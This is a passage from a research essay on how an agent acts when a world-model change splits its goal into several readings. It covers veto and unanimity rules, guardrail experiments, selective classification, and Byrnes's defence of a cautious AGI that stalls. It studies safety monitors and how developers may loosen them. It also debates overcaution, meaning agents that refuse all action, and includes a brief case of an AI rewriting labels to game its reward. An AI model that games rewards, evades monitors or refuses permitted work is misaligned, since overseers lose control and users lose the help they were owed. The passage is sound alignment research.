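The limit doesn't prevent paralysis if the agent gives each reading a veto over every step. Suppose e is 1 and a long plan gains 100 under one reading, and so at least 98 under the others. If the first step loses 0.1 under any reading, it is vetoed and the agent never starts the plan.

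In the corridor, e is n − 4, because the two scores are furthest apart at the targets and beyond. With five cells, e is 1, and any walk that gains more than 2 under one reading passes under both. With 100 cells, e is 96, and the result guarantees nothing, because no walk can gain 192.

The word "reachable" matters here. If a locked door just after cell 3 in the 100-cell corridor confines the agent to cells 1, 2 and 3, the left reading scores those cells −2, −1 and 0, and the right reading scores them −98, −97 and −96. The scores differ by 96 in each of these cells, but the gains are identical, so no move that raises one score lowers the other. Only the gains matter, so the designer can add 96 to the right reading's scores before applying the result, and e drops to 0.

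### Small changes that split a goal completely

De Blanc wanted nearly identical models to have nearly identical translations, which would make e small. If two translations of a new state differ only in where they send a share δ of the probability, their scores for that state differ by at most δ times the gap between the best and worst old values. In the earlier example, the old values run from −1 to 2, and de Blanc's map differs from either definite translation in where it sends about half of the middle cell. Their values for that cell can therefore differ by at most about 1.5, which is the actual difference.

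But de Blanc's condition requires only that the map be close to some isomorphism, and there may be several. Suppose the agent on the ring of four identical cells learns that its moves fail one time in a thousand. Its model has barely changed, but the four tied translations all satisfy the condition equally well, and their readings of the goal differ by a full point on the cell the agent was aiming for.

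The condition also doesn't specify which states have changed. A new model might match the old one in every state but one, and if the old goal's best and worst outcomes are both candidates for that state, the readings will differ there as much as possible. How much this matters depends on how likely the agent is to reach that state.

A more extreme case comes from the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines an AI that should keep his bank balance high. One reading of this goal is that the balance should always be high. Another is that it should be high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both readings fit everything that has happened so far, because the ledger has never been that long. Once it passes that length, the readings become exact opposites,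 and as Filan says, nothing is good under both.

Armstrong accepts that cautious ways of combining readings don't really work when the readings are strictly opposed. They work much better for goals that merely differ, such as making more paperclips and having more people flourish, because an AI can often provide more of both. He replies to Filan that a preference for a low balance after a certain date should have left some trace in the person's behavior, and that if nothing relevant has changed, the AI should ignore the flipped reading.

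This seems right, but it relies on someone deciding what counts as relevant. Armstrong admits that people make this judgment easily and that his example depends on it. The weights in his measure would help an agent that averages over readings, since a reading with an unexplained flip is more complicated and gets less weight. But the unanimity rule doesn't use weights, so the agent has to exclude such readings before it counts vetoes. Armstrong says in the interview that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible readings keeps growing, while the number of acceptable ones does not.

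### Large changes that leave a goal alone

Armstrong places all changes of model on a continuum, from a car in a new color to a change of ontology. The repainted car is obviously still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it may be unclear what to do. In his examples from physics, however, the amount of ambiguity doesn't match the size of the change. Relativity overturned Newton's mechanics, yet the old concept of energy has one clear successor. The everyday concept of temperature has two: the physicist's quantity, which is the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and how hot things feel to us. He adds that physics may be misleading because it looks tidy in hindsight, after people have discarded the alternatives.

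A goal such as "keep the room cool" could split into two readings if a new world model separates how warm people feel from how warm the air is. Opening a window on a cold night satisfies both. A fan makes people feel cooler, but its motor warms the air slightly, so the air-temperature reading would block it. The agent could still do its job if it had a window to open, but not if it had only a fan.

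His formal version of splintering compares models by translating the new model's predictions into the old model's terms and checking whether they match. If they match exactly, the new model is a pure refinement. For instance, a model of identical bouncing atoms can reproduce the ideal gas laws as statistics. If there are several kinds of atom, the gas laws turn out to be slightly wrong, and the mismatch gives a kind of distance between the models.

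That distance doesn't predict whether a goal will split into several readings. "Keep the pressure below a safe limit" still has one reading after the correction to the gas laws. The AI that noticed smiles may have predicted clicks just as it did before. Its new model could then be a pure refinement, with a distance of 0, even though its goal split into more than one reading. Armstrong isn't sure that the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking.

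Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee supports the same conclusion, because it requires the two models to agree only about the observations that the concept summarises. An agent could replace most of its other physics and still keep the concept of a gas's temperature.

One example of the approximate version is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it a thousand times and records whether heads or tails was more common. This record should translate well into a model that contains only the coin's bias. The theorem limits the remaining uncertainty about the record to about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a blind guess. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of fair.

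Those nearly fair coins show why low average disagreement isn't enough. An agent whose goal is to collect coins that mostly land heads will rarely face a dispute about whether a coin counts if it takes coins at random, but it will face one almost every time if it has some reason to look for borderline coins. The margin result requires a limit on disagreement for every outcome the agent can reach, which a low average doesn't guarantee.

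The risk of a stall therefore depends on how much the readings disagree about reachable outcomes. The size of the change in the model is a poor guide to that risk, although in the corridor the change and the disagreement happen to grow together, because each extra cell moves the targets one step further apart.

### One big step or several small ones

The number of readings can also depend on how the agent reached its present model. In an example from Armstrong, every red object in training is a cube, every blue object is an egg, and the reward counts red objects. Suppose that the agent's model includes only color. When the agent moves into a wider world where color and shape are unrelated, "count red objects" carries over without difficulty. It carries over again when the agent later learns to see shapes.

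If the agent compares its final model directly with the training data, it finds that "count cubes" fits the data just as well as "count red objects", so it has two readings of the goal. Neither small step revealed this split. Armstrong concludes that an AI should always look for splintering by going back to the training environment.

An agent that uses vetoes may stall if it follows this advice, because going back to the data gives it two readings of its goal. An agent that translates the goal step by step has one reading and can act on it, but only because its early model couldn't represent the other. In this example, the reading it has happens to be the right one. If the designer had been counting cubes and the agent's first model had represented only color, the agent would have pursued the wrong goal with no veto to stop it.

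### When a new model helps

More knowledge doesn't always mean more readings. Armstrong imagines an AI that is both a police officer and a social worker. In its training data it sometimes had to make people happy and sometimes had to enforce the law, but never both at once. When the two first conflict, it doesn't know how to extend the reward. Later it may develop a more general concept, such as the approval of its programmers, who like both happy people and law enforcement. That concept fits all the training data and also applies when the two conflict.

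This frees the agent only if the new reading replaces the old ones. If the agent adds approval to its list and keeps the other two readings, every earlier veto still stands. The agent therefore needs a reason to drop the old readings even though they fit the data as well as the new one does, and that reason would have to be that the new concept is more general.

A better model can also reveal new actions. Suppose the agent is in cell 6 of a ten-cell corridor, three steps from each target, and discovers a sliding partition that it can close just after cell 4. If it walks to cell 3 and closes the partition, it will be third from the left and second from the right in a corridor of four cells. The whole plan gains 3 under both readings. But if the agent checks each step separately, the reading that counts from the right vetoes the first step. The designer also might not be pleased with the plan,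 because neither reading puts any value on the rest of the corridor.

The partition shows that the agent's actions can bring features together. They can also push features apart, and Armstrong thinks this calls for extra caution. In the training data for his police officer, the law is fixed, so "enforce the law" has one meaning. A powerful enough AI could change the law, and then it matters whether the goal was to enforce whatever law is in force or the law as it was before the change. The AI could do very well on the first reading by legalizing everything.

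Vetoes cope better with a split that the agent's own actions would cause than with one that comes from outside. As long as the agent leaves the law alone, the readings agree about the null action and about ordinary police work, so a veto blocks only the attempt to rewrite the law. But in the long corridor, the readings already disagree about the place where the agent is standing, so it can't choose to stay where they agree.

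The looser unanimity rule is less reliable here. The interview describes an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". If the AI learns to change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. The picture then scores higher under the text reading and the same under the smile reading. The strict rule blocks this because the gain under the smile reading is 0, but the looser rule allows it.

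### When nothing carries over

If the world model changes enough, an old concept may have no acceptable translation. Armstrong says that the ancient Greek idea of air and fire as elements has no real counterpart in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds. Filan objects that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree about which is which. Both could be right, since people kept the everyday use of the words after dropping the theory of elements.

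If the world model moves far enough from the original, an agent that accepts only translations above some standard of fit might have none left. With no readings, "every reading prefers this action" would be true of every action, so the unanimity rule would no longer block anything. De Blanc's method avoids this because it always returns the best translation it can find, however poor. An agent with a minimum standard needs a separate rule for when no translation qualifies.

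Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, argues that AI alignment depends on the ability to extend values to new situations. He contrasts this with extending factual concepts, which a model can drop when they stop being useful. Biologists discarded vitalism, the idea of a special life force, but an AI with the goal of preventing suffering can't discard the concept of suffering just because its new model doesn't include it.

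### Finding the readings in a trained system

So far, someone has had to list the readings by hand. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train a system to find them. They start with training data in which two concepts always appear together, such as huskies and snow. The labels can't show which concept the designer meant, so the researchers train several classifiers at once, each of which has to match those labels. On new, unlabelled data, they train the classifiers to disagree more confidently about the examples where they already disagree most.

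The method, ACE, requires the designer to assume a lower limit on the mix rate, the probability that any two of the concepts give different answers on a new example. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six sets of images and text, varying the true mix rate from 10% to 100%. With the limit set at 10%, ACE did better than the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but its performance dropped as the rate rose. With the limit at 50%, it did better than the others at true rates of 50% and above but did badly below that.

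The poor results below the limit would be a concern for an agent with vetoes. If training requires more disagreement than the world contains, some of the classifiers' disagreements may be artificial, and each of these could cause a veto over something the real concepts agree on.

The new data also determines which concepts the system finds. Armstrong describes a simple case in which each image has one digit above another, and both are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any curve of any digit could also be used to tell the images apart, so the training data supports hundreds of readings. If the new images pair a 0 with a 1, the useful split is between top and bottom. If they swap the left and right halves of digits, a different split is useful. The readings worth keeping are those that give different answers in the situations the system meets.

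The mix rate measures how often concepts disagree, while the margin result depends on how much they disagree. A mix rate of 1% could be harmless if the disputed cases involve blurry photographs, or disastrous if they involve pedestrians. An agent's mix rate also depends on what it does. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin is always at the far right during training, so agents learn to run right and ignore the coin if it is moved. *CoinRun* (2023) presents ACE as a remedy and reports success in one test environment. If the coin is halfway along, "get the coin" and "go right" agree for the first half of the level, so an agent that requires both to approve will reach the coin without a veto, but one that starts beyond the coin will face a dispute at every step.

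## What has been measured when agreement is required before acting?

No published experiment seems to have given an agent more and more translations of one goal and counted how often it stalls. The nearest evidence comes from robots that plan for the worst of several reward functions, a guardrail that rejects actions based on its most alarming theory, and programs that answer only when every hypothesis that fits their data gives the same answer. Most of these studies measured mistakes avoided, and only some also measured how much the systems left undone.

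### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their cautious robot on small grid maps called Lavaland, where it had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer wrote the reward for maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experimenters compared the share of runs in which the cautious robot entered a lava cell with the share for a robot that took the designer's reward literally.

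The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer's maps gave no information about lava's value. In another, two sensors had always agreed about the terrain until the robot encountered lava, which registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. This is a small example of model splintering. The cautious robot headed for the target on which both sensors agreed.

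In the two harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each cell and no lava indicator. The designer either fitted a reward directly to 1,000 sampled measurements of dirt, grass and target, or trained a classifier to sort cells into those three types and assigned a reward to each type.

The cautious robot avoided lava better than the literal one, even with raw measurements. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It had to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and there was a fair chance it would label at least one as a target. When that happens, every reading that depends on the label scores the cell as a target, so no reading can tell it from a real target and veto it.

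A robot that never left its starting cell would also have had a perfect record, since it would never have touched lava. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a robot that found a safe route from one that gave up. It also didn't measure the value of the opportunities the robot missed, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this loss, noting that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold.

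The test maps probably had too little lava to make the robot give up often. On a large grid where each cell turns to lava independently, a lava-free route across usually exists until lava covers about 41% of the cells. Lavaland's maps group similar terrain together, so that figure is only a rough guide, but the 5% lava in the test maps is far below it. An experimenter could find out when the robot stalls by raising the share of lava and counting the runs that end where they began.

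Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several ways of planning for the worst case. Taking the minimum at each step instead of once per path made the largest difference. They think this was more robust because the robot works from a limited sample of readings. With one minimum per path, a single sampled reading has to rate every type of terrain low, whereas with a minimum at each step, different readings can rate different terrains low.

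As a made-up example, suppose there are four types of terrain, the robot has 50 sampled readings, and each reading has a one in ten chance of being pessimistic about each terrain, independently. The chance that every terrain has at least one pessimistic reading is 98%, but the chance that any single reading is pessimistic about all four is only 0.5%. The step-by-step robot in effect judges its path by the worst of all 50⁴ (6.25 million) combinations of the sampled weights. That combination has the lowest weight for each terrain, and it may be a reading that nobody would have proposed.

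So the step-by-step minimum did well partly because it made up for readings missing from the sample. An agent with a complete set of readings would get less of that benefit.

The training zero point did best of the three. It would probably also keep a robot moving towards targets in cases where a zero at the starting cell would make it stay where it is.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built on this work with a robot that operates on 12-by-12 grids and also asks a person which of several reward functions produces the best behavior on a given map. The maps come in batches, and later batches can contain new features. He compared the cautious planner with one that plans on the average of its sampled rewards and with one that knows the true reward. The last comparison can show how much reward the robot gives up by being cautious. Liampas reports that his method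 was more efficient and accurate than earlier ones and adapted quickly to new features. He also observed "blindness to success", a known weakness of risk-averse learning in which an agent that focuses mainly on bad outcomes misses strategies that work.

One of his two planning rules takes the worst sampled reward for each cell. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which can behave quite differently from a veto. Suppose an action gains 1 under one reading and 9 under another. The average is 5 and the variance is 16, so with a multiple of 1 the action scores −11 and ranks below doing nothing, even though it gains under both readings. An action that gains 0.5 under one reading and loses 0.1 under the other scores 0.11 and passes, despite the loss. We can therefore learn little about unanimity from results for the variance rule.

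Having many goals does not by itself stop an agent from acting. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) made an agent balance its main reward against keeping its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary rewards. The agent behaved conservatively but still effectively, even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. Under the coin-toss model, if ten random reward functions each had a veto, about one action in a thousand would pass. This agent could instead trade a loss on one auxiliary goal against a gain on the main one.

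### A guardrail with 1,024 theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a veto can leave an agent with nothing to do. The agent repeatedly pulls one of ten arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. Some features pay one point and the others pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which. The reward from an arm is the number of its features that pay, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Since each feature either pays or doesn't, there are 1,024 theories about which ones pay, all equally likely at the start.

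An episode lasts up to 25 pulls. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Before each pull, a guardrail estimates each arm's chance of causing an explosion and rejects any arm whose chance is above a limit C. If it rejects all ten arms, the episode ends.

Bengio and colleagues compared several ways to estimate the chance of an explosion. One averages the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is given the rewards so far. Another takes the highest prediction from any plausible theory. For comparison, they ran a guardrail that uses the true theory.

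A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how many theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. If four theories have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, their ratios to these combined probabilities are 1, 0.375, 0.158 and 0.05, so an α of 0.5 keeps one theory, 0.3 keeps two, 0.1 keeps three and 0.01 keeps all four. When the 1,024 theories are equally likely, an α of 0.1 keeps ten, and which ten depends on how the program breaks ties.

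Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but when C was 0.1 and α was high, explosions came early enough to reduce it. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising C made little difference, because the theory that predicted the most danger tended to overestimate it. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to those of averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. Knowing the true theory didn't prevent explosions when C was 0.1, since a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives about a 93% chance of an explosion.

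A hand calculation shows how much the guardrail rejects on the first pull. The explosion threshold is the expected mean reward of the best arm, about 4.1 points if the same threshold applies to all episodes. Under the most alarming theory, every feature on an arm adds to its reward. An arm with three features then has a 13% chance of exploding, so a 10% limit permits only arms with two features or fewer. A guardrail that averages the theories gives each feature an even chance of adding reward and permits arms with up to four features.

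| Limit on risk (C) | How the guardrail estimates risk | Arms it permits | Chance that it rejects all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Average of the theories | 38% | 1% |
| 10% | Most alarming of all 1,024 theories | 5% | 57% |
| 1% | Average of the theories | 5% | 57% |
| 1% | Most alarming of all 1,024 theories | 1% | 90% |

With all the theories on the list and a limit of 10%, more than half of the episodes would end before the first pull. Lowering the limit to 1% affects the first pull the same way as switching from the average to the most alarming theory, so an averaging agent can stall just as badly if its designer sets the limit low enough.

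Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every step, and the true risk is never higher than the guardrail's estimate. In the experiment the initial probability is 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. At that setting all 1,024 theories are on the list at the start, so the guarantee holds where the guardrail blocks the most.

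In a separate test with arms pulled at random, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk of arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%, and to overestimate the risk of many less dangerous arms. A guardrail that uses a short list of theories can thus issue unnecessary vetoes and miss necessary ones in the same episode.

More evidence can lift a veto. If a pull suggests that a feature doesn't earn reward, the worst case improves for every other arm with that feature. But the agent gets evidence only from the arms it pulls, so it gets none once the guardrail has rejected all ten.

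The theories in this experiment are about how the world works, so every reward helps to test them. Readings of a goal differ about what the designer wanted, and experience may never test that. Bengio and colleagues' general framework allows for uncertainty about the meaning of "harm", though the experiment doesn't include it. They discuss a case that resembles competing readings. On one theory, "harm" means that harm has occurred, and on another it means that the system has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so their relative probability never changes. A small enough α keeps both on the list. This may lead the agent to avoid tampering with the records, but it also means that ordinary experience will never remove the mistaken theory.

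They name overcaution as an open problem, since a simple theory that fits the data might class harmless actions as harmful, and suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a theorem about such an agent, which considers every conceivable environment and so can't rule out that an unprecedented event would bring the lowest possible reward from then on. The agent defers to mentors when safety requires it. The theorem limits the number of these steps to a constant, so the share of time spent deferring shrinks towards zero. The constant may still be large, and the result depends on having a mentor who can act when the agent can't.

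### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Measurements of how caution changes with data are easier to find for programs that make predictions, where answering "don't know" corresponds to the null action. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a classifier that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its training examples and answers only where all those hypotheses agree. They assume that one of the original hypotheses is exactly right. That hypothesis is never eliminated, so the classifier's answers are never wrong.

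No other strategy with this guarantee can answer more often. A strategy that answered a question on which two consistent hypotheses disagree could be wrong, because either hypothesis might be the true one.

The share of cases that the classifier answers is its coverage. If there are N hypotheses and m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) · (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

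The proof considers groups of hypotheses with some disagreement among their members on at least a share ε of cases. Such a group can remain consistent with the training data only if no training example falls among those cases, because any example that does proves at least one member wrong. The probability that no example falls there is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2ᴺ groups, so the probability that any such group remains consistent is at most 2ᴺ(1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula.

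With 1,024 hypotheses and δ at 5%, the formula guarantees no coverage until there are more than 700 examples, then 29% with 1,000 examples, 64% with 2,000 and 93% with 10,000. A learner that picks one consistent hypothesis and always answers needs far fewer examples, because its error depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 examples, the standard limit on its error is about 1%.

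Unanimity needs that much more data only in bad cases. In one such case from El-Yaniv and Wiener, each hypothesis labels a different item positive and all the others negative, so a negative example eliminates only one hypothesis. The earlier menu, on which each of 100 readings forbade a different action, has the same structure.

If there are infinitely many hypotheses, a classifier that answers only when all the hypotheses consistent with its data agree may never answer. In one example, the data points lie on two arcs that curve towards each other, and the hypotheses are the straight lines that might separate them. However many points the classifier has seen, the region where all the consistent lines agree touches each arc only at those points, so a new point falls outside it with probability 1. But if the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the share of points the classifier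 answers approaches 100% as the number of examples grows. The number of hypotheses is infinite in both examples, so the difference comes from how often new points fall where the hypotheses disagree. An agent has some control over this through the actions it considers.

These guarantees assume that some hypothesis is exactly right. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop this assumption and require only that the classifier do as well as the best hypothesis on the cases it answers. The share of cases it rejects still shrinks with more data, but more slowly. In the most favorable case, halving that share takes about four times as many examples. They couldn't compute the exact strategy efficiently, so in practice they used an approximation.

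Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, measured how often such a program answers on real data. Their program learns to translate questions into database queries from examples that pair a whole question with a whole query. Many mappings from words to query parts may fit these examples, and the program answers only if all of them give the same result. It can often do so for a question it has never seen. For example, if it knows the queries for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", it can subtract the second from the first and add the third to get the query for "area of Ohio".

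Khani and colleagues tested their program on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every query part the program gave was correct. It recovered 70% of the parts in the test questions and could assemble a complete query for 59% of the questions. The best system at the time had 91.1% precision and recall, though the researchers note that the figures aren't quite comparable. Very roughly, requiring unanimity replaced a 9% error rate with no errors but left four questions in ten unanswered.

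More training examples increased the share of query parts recovered, while precision stayed at 100%. Choosing examples that each added information the others couldn't supply halved the number needed for the same result.

Two of their comparisons come close to the missing experiment, because the set of candidate mappings grows while the task stays the same. In tests on artificial data, they allowed mappings with whole-number entries only, then any non-negative numbers, then any numbers at all, so each set contained the one before. With the larger sets, the program answered somewhat fewer questions for the same amount of data, although it reached 100% with all three once it had enough. They also found that the more mistakes they allowed for in the training labels, the more mappings fitted and the fewer questions the program could answer.

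On GeoQuery, the larger set of mappings, which allowed negative numbers, did better than the set limited to non-negative ones, because one query part appears in every query except those whose question contains a proper noun. The simplest way to represent this is for each proper noun to subtract that part, and the non-negative set excluded the mapping that does so. Similarly, a designer who removes some of an agent's translations to avoid vetoes may remove the right one.

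Allowing any numbers in the mappings usually leaves infinitely many consistent ones, but the program still answered most questions. This fits the earlier point that the number of readings is a poor measure of how much they block. In Khani and colleagues' work, agreement depends on whether a new question is a combination of old ones. If it is, all the mappings give the same answer.

The program doesn't need to compare all the mappings. It picks two at random from inside the set, and if they agree on a question then, with probability 1, all of them do. An agent checking for vetoes couldn't rely on this shortcut. If an action's gain ranges from −0.01 to 10 across the readings, two readings picked at random will almost certainly both approve it. The agent would have to search for the smallest gain. An earlier version of the method does a similar search, computing the minimum and maximum of a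 score over all the mappings.

Khani and colleagues also trained their program on artificial data chosen to be unfavorable to it. The program answered a smaller share of the questions, but its precision stayed at 100%, while a program that used one best-fitting mapping made errors. This matters for an agent whose world model has changed, leaving it in unfamiliar situations. As long as the right reading is in its set of readings, the agent will do less but won't do anything that reading opposes.

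Coverage is an optimistic estimate of how often an agent could act. When every hypothesis predicts "no", the classifier can answer, but an agent checking whether an action is better than doing nothing is still blocked. The classifier also keeps receiving labelled examples whether or not it answers, while a stalled agent may receive none.

### Several safety checks at once

Machines can also stall when an action must pass several separate safety checks. Suppose five checks each wrongly refuse 2% of acceptable requests. The whole system wrongly refuses 2% if they all refuse the same requests, 9.6% if their errors are independent, and 10% if their errors never overlap. Testing each check separately therefore leaves the system's rate anywhere from 2% to 10%, and only testing them together can narrow that range.

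Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes how a robot could become paralysed in this way. A safety monitor forbids it to enter slightly risky cells, a mission timer penalises detours, and an energy manager discourages it from accelerating from rest. If committing to a plan also carries a small penalty, waiting one more moment can look slightly better each time the robot replans. It then keeps planning and never moves, although no single rule required it to stop.

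His example is an illustration on a small grid, and its paralysis can come from near-ties between options as well as from vetoes. He pairs such patterns with simple detectors, including the ratio of planning to movement and progress per time step. In Lavaland, the same measurements would distinguish the robots that found a way around the lava from any that never set out.

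## Is an agent that cannot act a safe agent?

A Lavaland robot that never leaves its starting cell touches no lava, and Howard's robot that replans forever never hits anything. Whether they are safe depends on what happens around them while they stand still. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the minimum rule over the pieces of a plan, has defended the stalled agent but warns about what its developers will do next.

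### Byrnes's case

Byrnes writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that works on the same principles as the brain and can do everything human minds can do. In a series of essays last revised in January 2026, he supposes that programmers give such a system an abstract goal like "human flourishing". In the system's world model, that concept is a bundle of learned associations, and no future world will match it exactly. A powerful system that looked for the closest match might stop human society from ever changing. It might even replace people with an endless computer game about people, if the game matched the bundle slightly better than any future it could bring about with real people.

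Byrnes therefore wants a monitor that detects when the system is considering a plan for which its concepts break down. Signs could include a wide spread in the plan's predicted scores, or scores that used to move together no longer doing so. The monitor would then mark the plan as bad. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect such plans, but says he knows of no good answer to what the system should do next. The most straightforward option is to reject the plan.

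A system built this way may do nothing because every plan seems too uncertain or risky. Byrnes calls this a failure, but "not a dangerous failure mode", unless someone has foolishly put the system in charge of a burning airplane. He thinks it is acceptable for the first AGIs to stall sometimes, because they could still invent new technology, where a delay does little harm, and help design safer successors.

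His defense relies on the difference between harm the agent causes and harm it lets happen. He wants early systems to treat a bad event as much worse if it is their own fault. He dislikes some effects of this attitude in people, such as blame avoidance, but thinks it would make an AGI cautious and lead it to default to inaction when in doubt. Holding back also limits the damage a system can do if it has the wrong goals.

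### Turning the caution down

An agent that always stalls is useless, and Byrnes expects its programmers to keep reducing its caution until it does something useful. He says it is unclear whether the remaining caution would be enough for safety.

In the earlier table of gains, the worst loss is 3 for actions A and B, and 4 for action C. Suppose the developer lets the agent ignore losses up to some limit, and raises the limit until the agent acts. The developer stops at 3, when A and B pass. They chose that limit only because it let the agent act on this menu, without checking whether a loss of 3 is tolerable. The limit also applies to the next menu, where the agent may choose an action that loses 3 under some reading even though a harmless one is available.

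Developers also notice a stalled agent at once but never see the harm that a veto prevented. In Bengio and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, the safety guarantee held only at the settings where the guardrail blocked the most. A developer who adjusted the guardrail until the agent earned a good reward would probably have lost the guarantee without noticing.

Competition adds to the pressure. Byrnes expects some people to choose "less safe but more capable" because their company is about to fail or their child is dying of cancer. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he asks whether a firm that keeps pausing its AGI to inspect it will lose out to a more careless firm that runs its AGI at full speed. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common model of such choices, in which developers will give up only a limited amount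 of usefulness and do so where it adds the most safety. On that model, a veto rule that often stalls the system has to prevent a lot of harm to justify the lost usefulness. The post warns that developers don't necessarily choose this way, so they might drop the rule even if it were justified.

Byrnes accepts that a safety measure may make a system less capable, as testing before release does. He would discard a proposal if an unsafe system could do things that the cautious one couldn't do even with more time and money, and the cautious one also couldn't do useful research on AI safety. In 2021 he wrote that he didn't know enough to say whether his own cautious design met this standard. The experiments in the previous section don't settle the question, because none of them involved a system that could do useful safety research.

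### The moving train

A commenter on the 2021 essay objected that a real-time control system has no neutral option. It has to output a command between 30 and 1,000 times a second, and in the trolley problem "leave the lever alone" is one of the possible commands. Every track carries some risk of harm, so a properly engineered system picks the one with the least expected harm. On this view, a system that stops deciding and lets the trolley hit the larger group has a bug.

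Byrnes replied that minimizing expected harm is a dangerous rule for an AGI. If "harm" means death and injury, the system has a reason to lock everyone in underground bunkers with padded walls. If the code miscalculates harm in some unusual case, the system may find that case and do something worse. He wrote that a stalled train controller is dangerous in an everyday way but isn't a global catastrophe, and that trains don't need an AGI anyway, since self-driving trains existed in the 1960s.

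He found the electric grid harder. Stopping a cascading blackout may require someone to diagnose a new kind of fault in a split second, and a controller that froze would be a serious problem. He advised leaving people in charge of the grid for now and asking the first AGIs to help work out a better arrangement.

The commenter answered that we most need an AGI to keep people alive as long as possible, and that such a system would constantly face situations where every option causes some harm. For example, a patient with a fast-growing tumor may die in surgery, may be poisoned by the drugs, and will get worse without treatment. If one reading of "do no harm" covers letting a patient die, it rules out waiting as well as treatment, and the agent is in the strict form of paralysis. Byrnes's exception for inaction would allow the agent to wait, but the patient would be no better off.

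This limits Byrnes's argument without refuting it. If the agent only advises a surgeon, the surgeon can still operate when the agent stalls. His claim that paralysis is harmless is much stronger for an adviser than for a system that people rely on to act.

### A rule against every risk

Lawyers have had a similar debate about the precautionary principle, under which regulators should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticizes a strong form that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and not regulating both create risks, so it forbids both and everything in between.

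People still find the principle usable, Sunstein argues, because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses from the status quo more than missed gains, tend to believe that nature is benign, and worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, so their caution is selective. Sunstein cites a comparison in which Europe was more cautious about hormones in beef and the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease.

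The unanimity rule has a similar problem. It compares every action with the null action, so it ignores the −3 that doing nothing scored under reading 2 in the earlier table. An agent can also appear to have a safe default only because nobody included a reading that penalizes inaction.

Defenders of precaution can reply that it need not cover every kind of harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, applies it to threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. Under the European Commission's guidance, regulators should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. Sunstein considers these weaker versions sensible and argues against the strong one. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that the strong version isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

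The reply also works for an agent with several readings of its goal. In the same table, every option scored below 0 under some reading, so the rule permitted none of them. If only scores below −2 count as serious, the rule permits A, B and C and forbids only doing nothing.

Byrnes similarly separates everyday danger from global catastrophe. He accepts a stalled train because he cares most about irreversible accidents. But he also exempts inaction from the test, and limiting the test to serious harm doesn't by itself justify that exemption. The limited test would still forbid inaction that causes serious harm.

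Someone still has to decide what counts as serious. If a score of −1 counts, all four options fail again. Many delays also do irreversible harm to someone, such as a patient who dies before a drug is approved. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, proposes balancing costs against benefits instead. For an agent, that is close to averaging over its readings of the goal, which requires the probabilities that a cautious designer didn't trust.

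### What counts as doing nothing

In regulation, "inaction" can mean opposite things. A new factory opens if the regulator does nothing, but not if its owner does nothing. The 1982 World Charter for Nature, which Sunstein quotes, makes not opening the factory the default, because it says that activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand their possible adverse effects.

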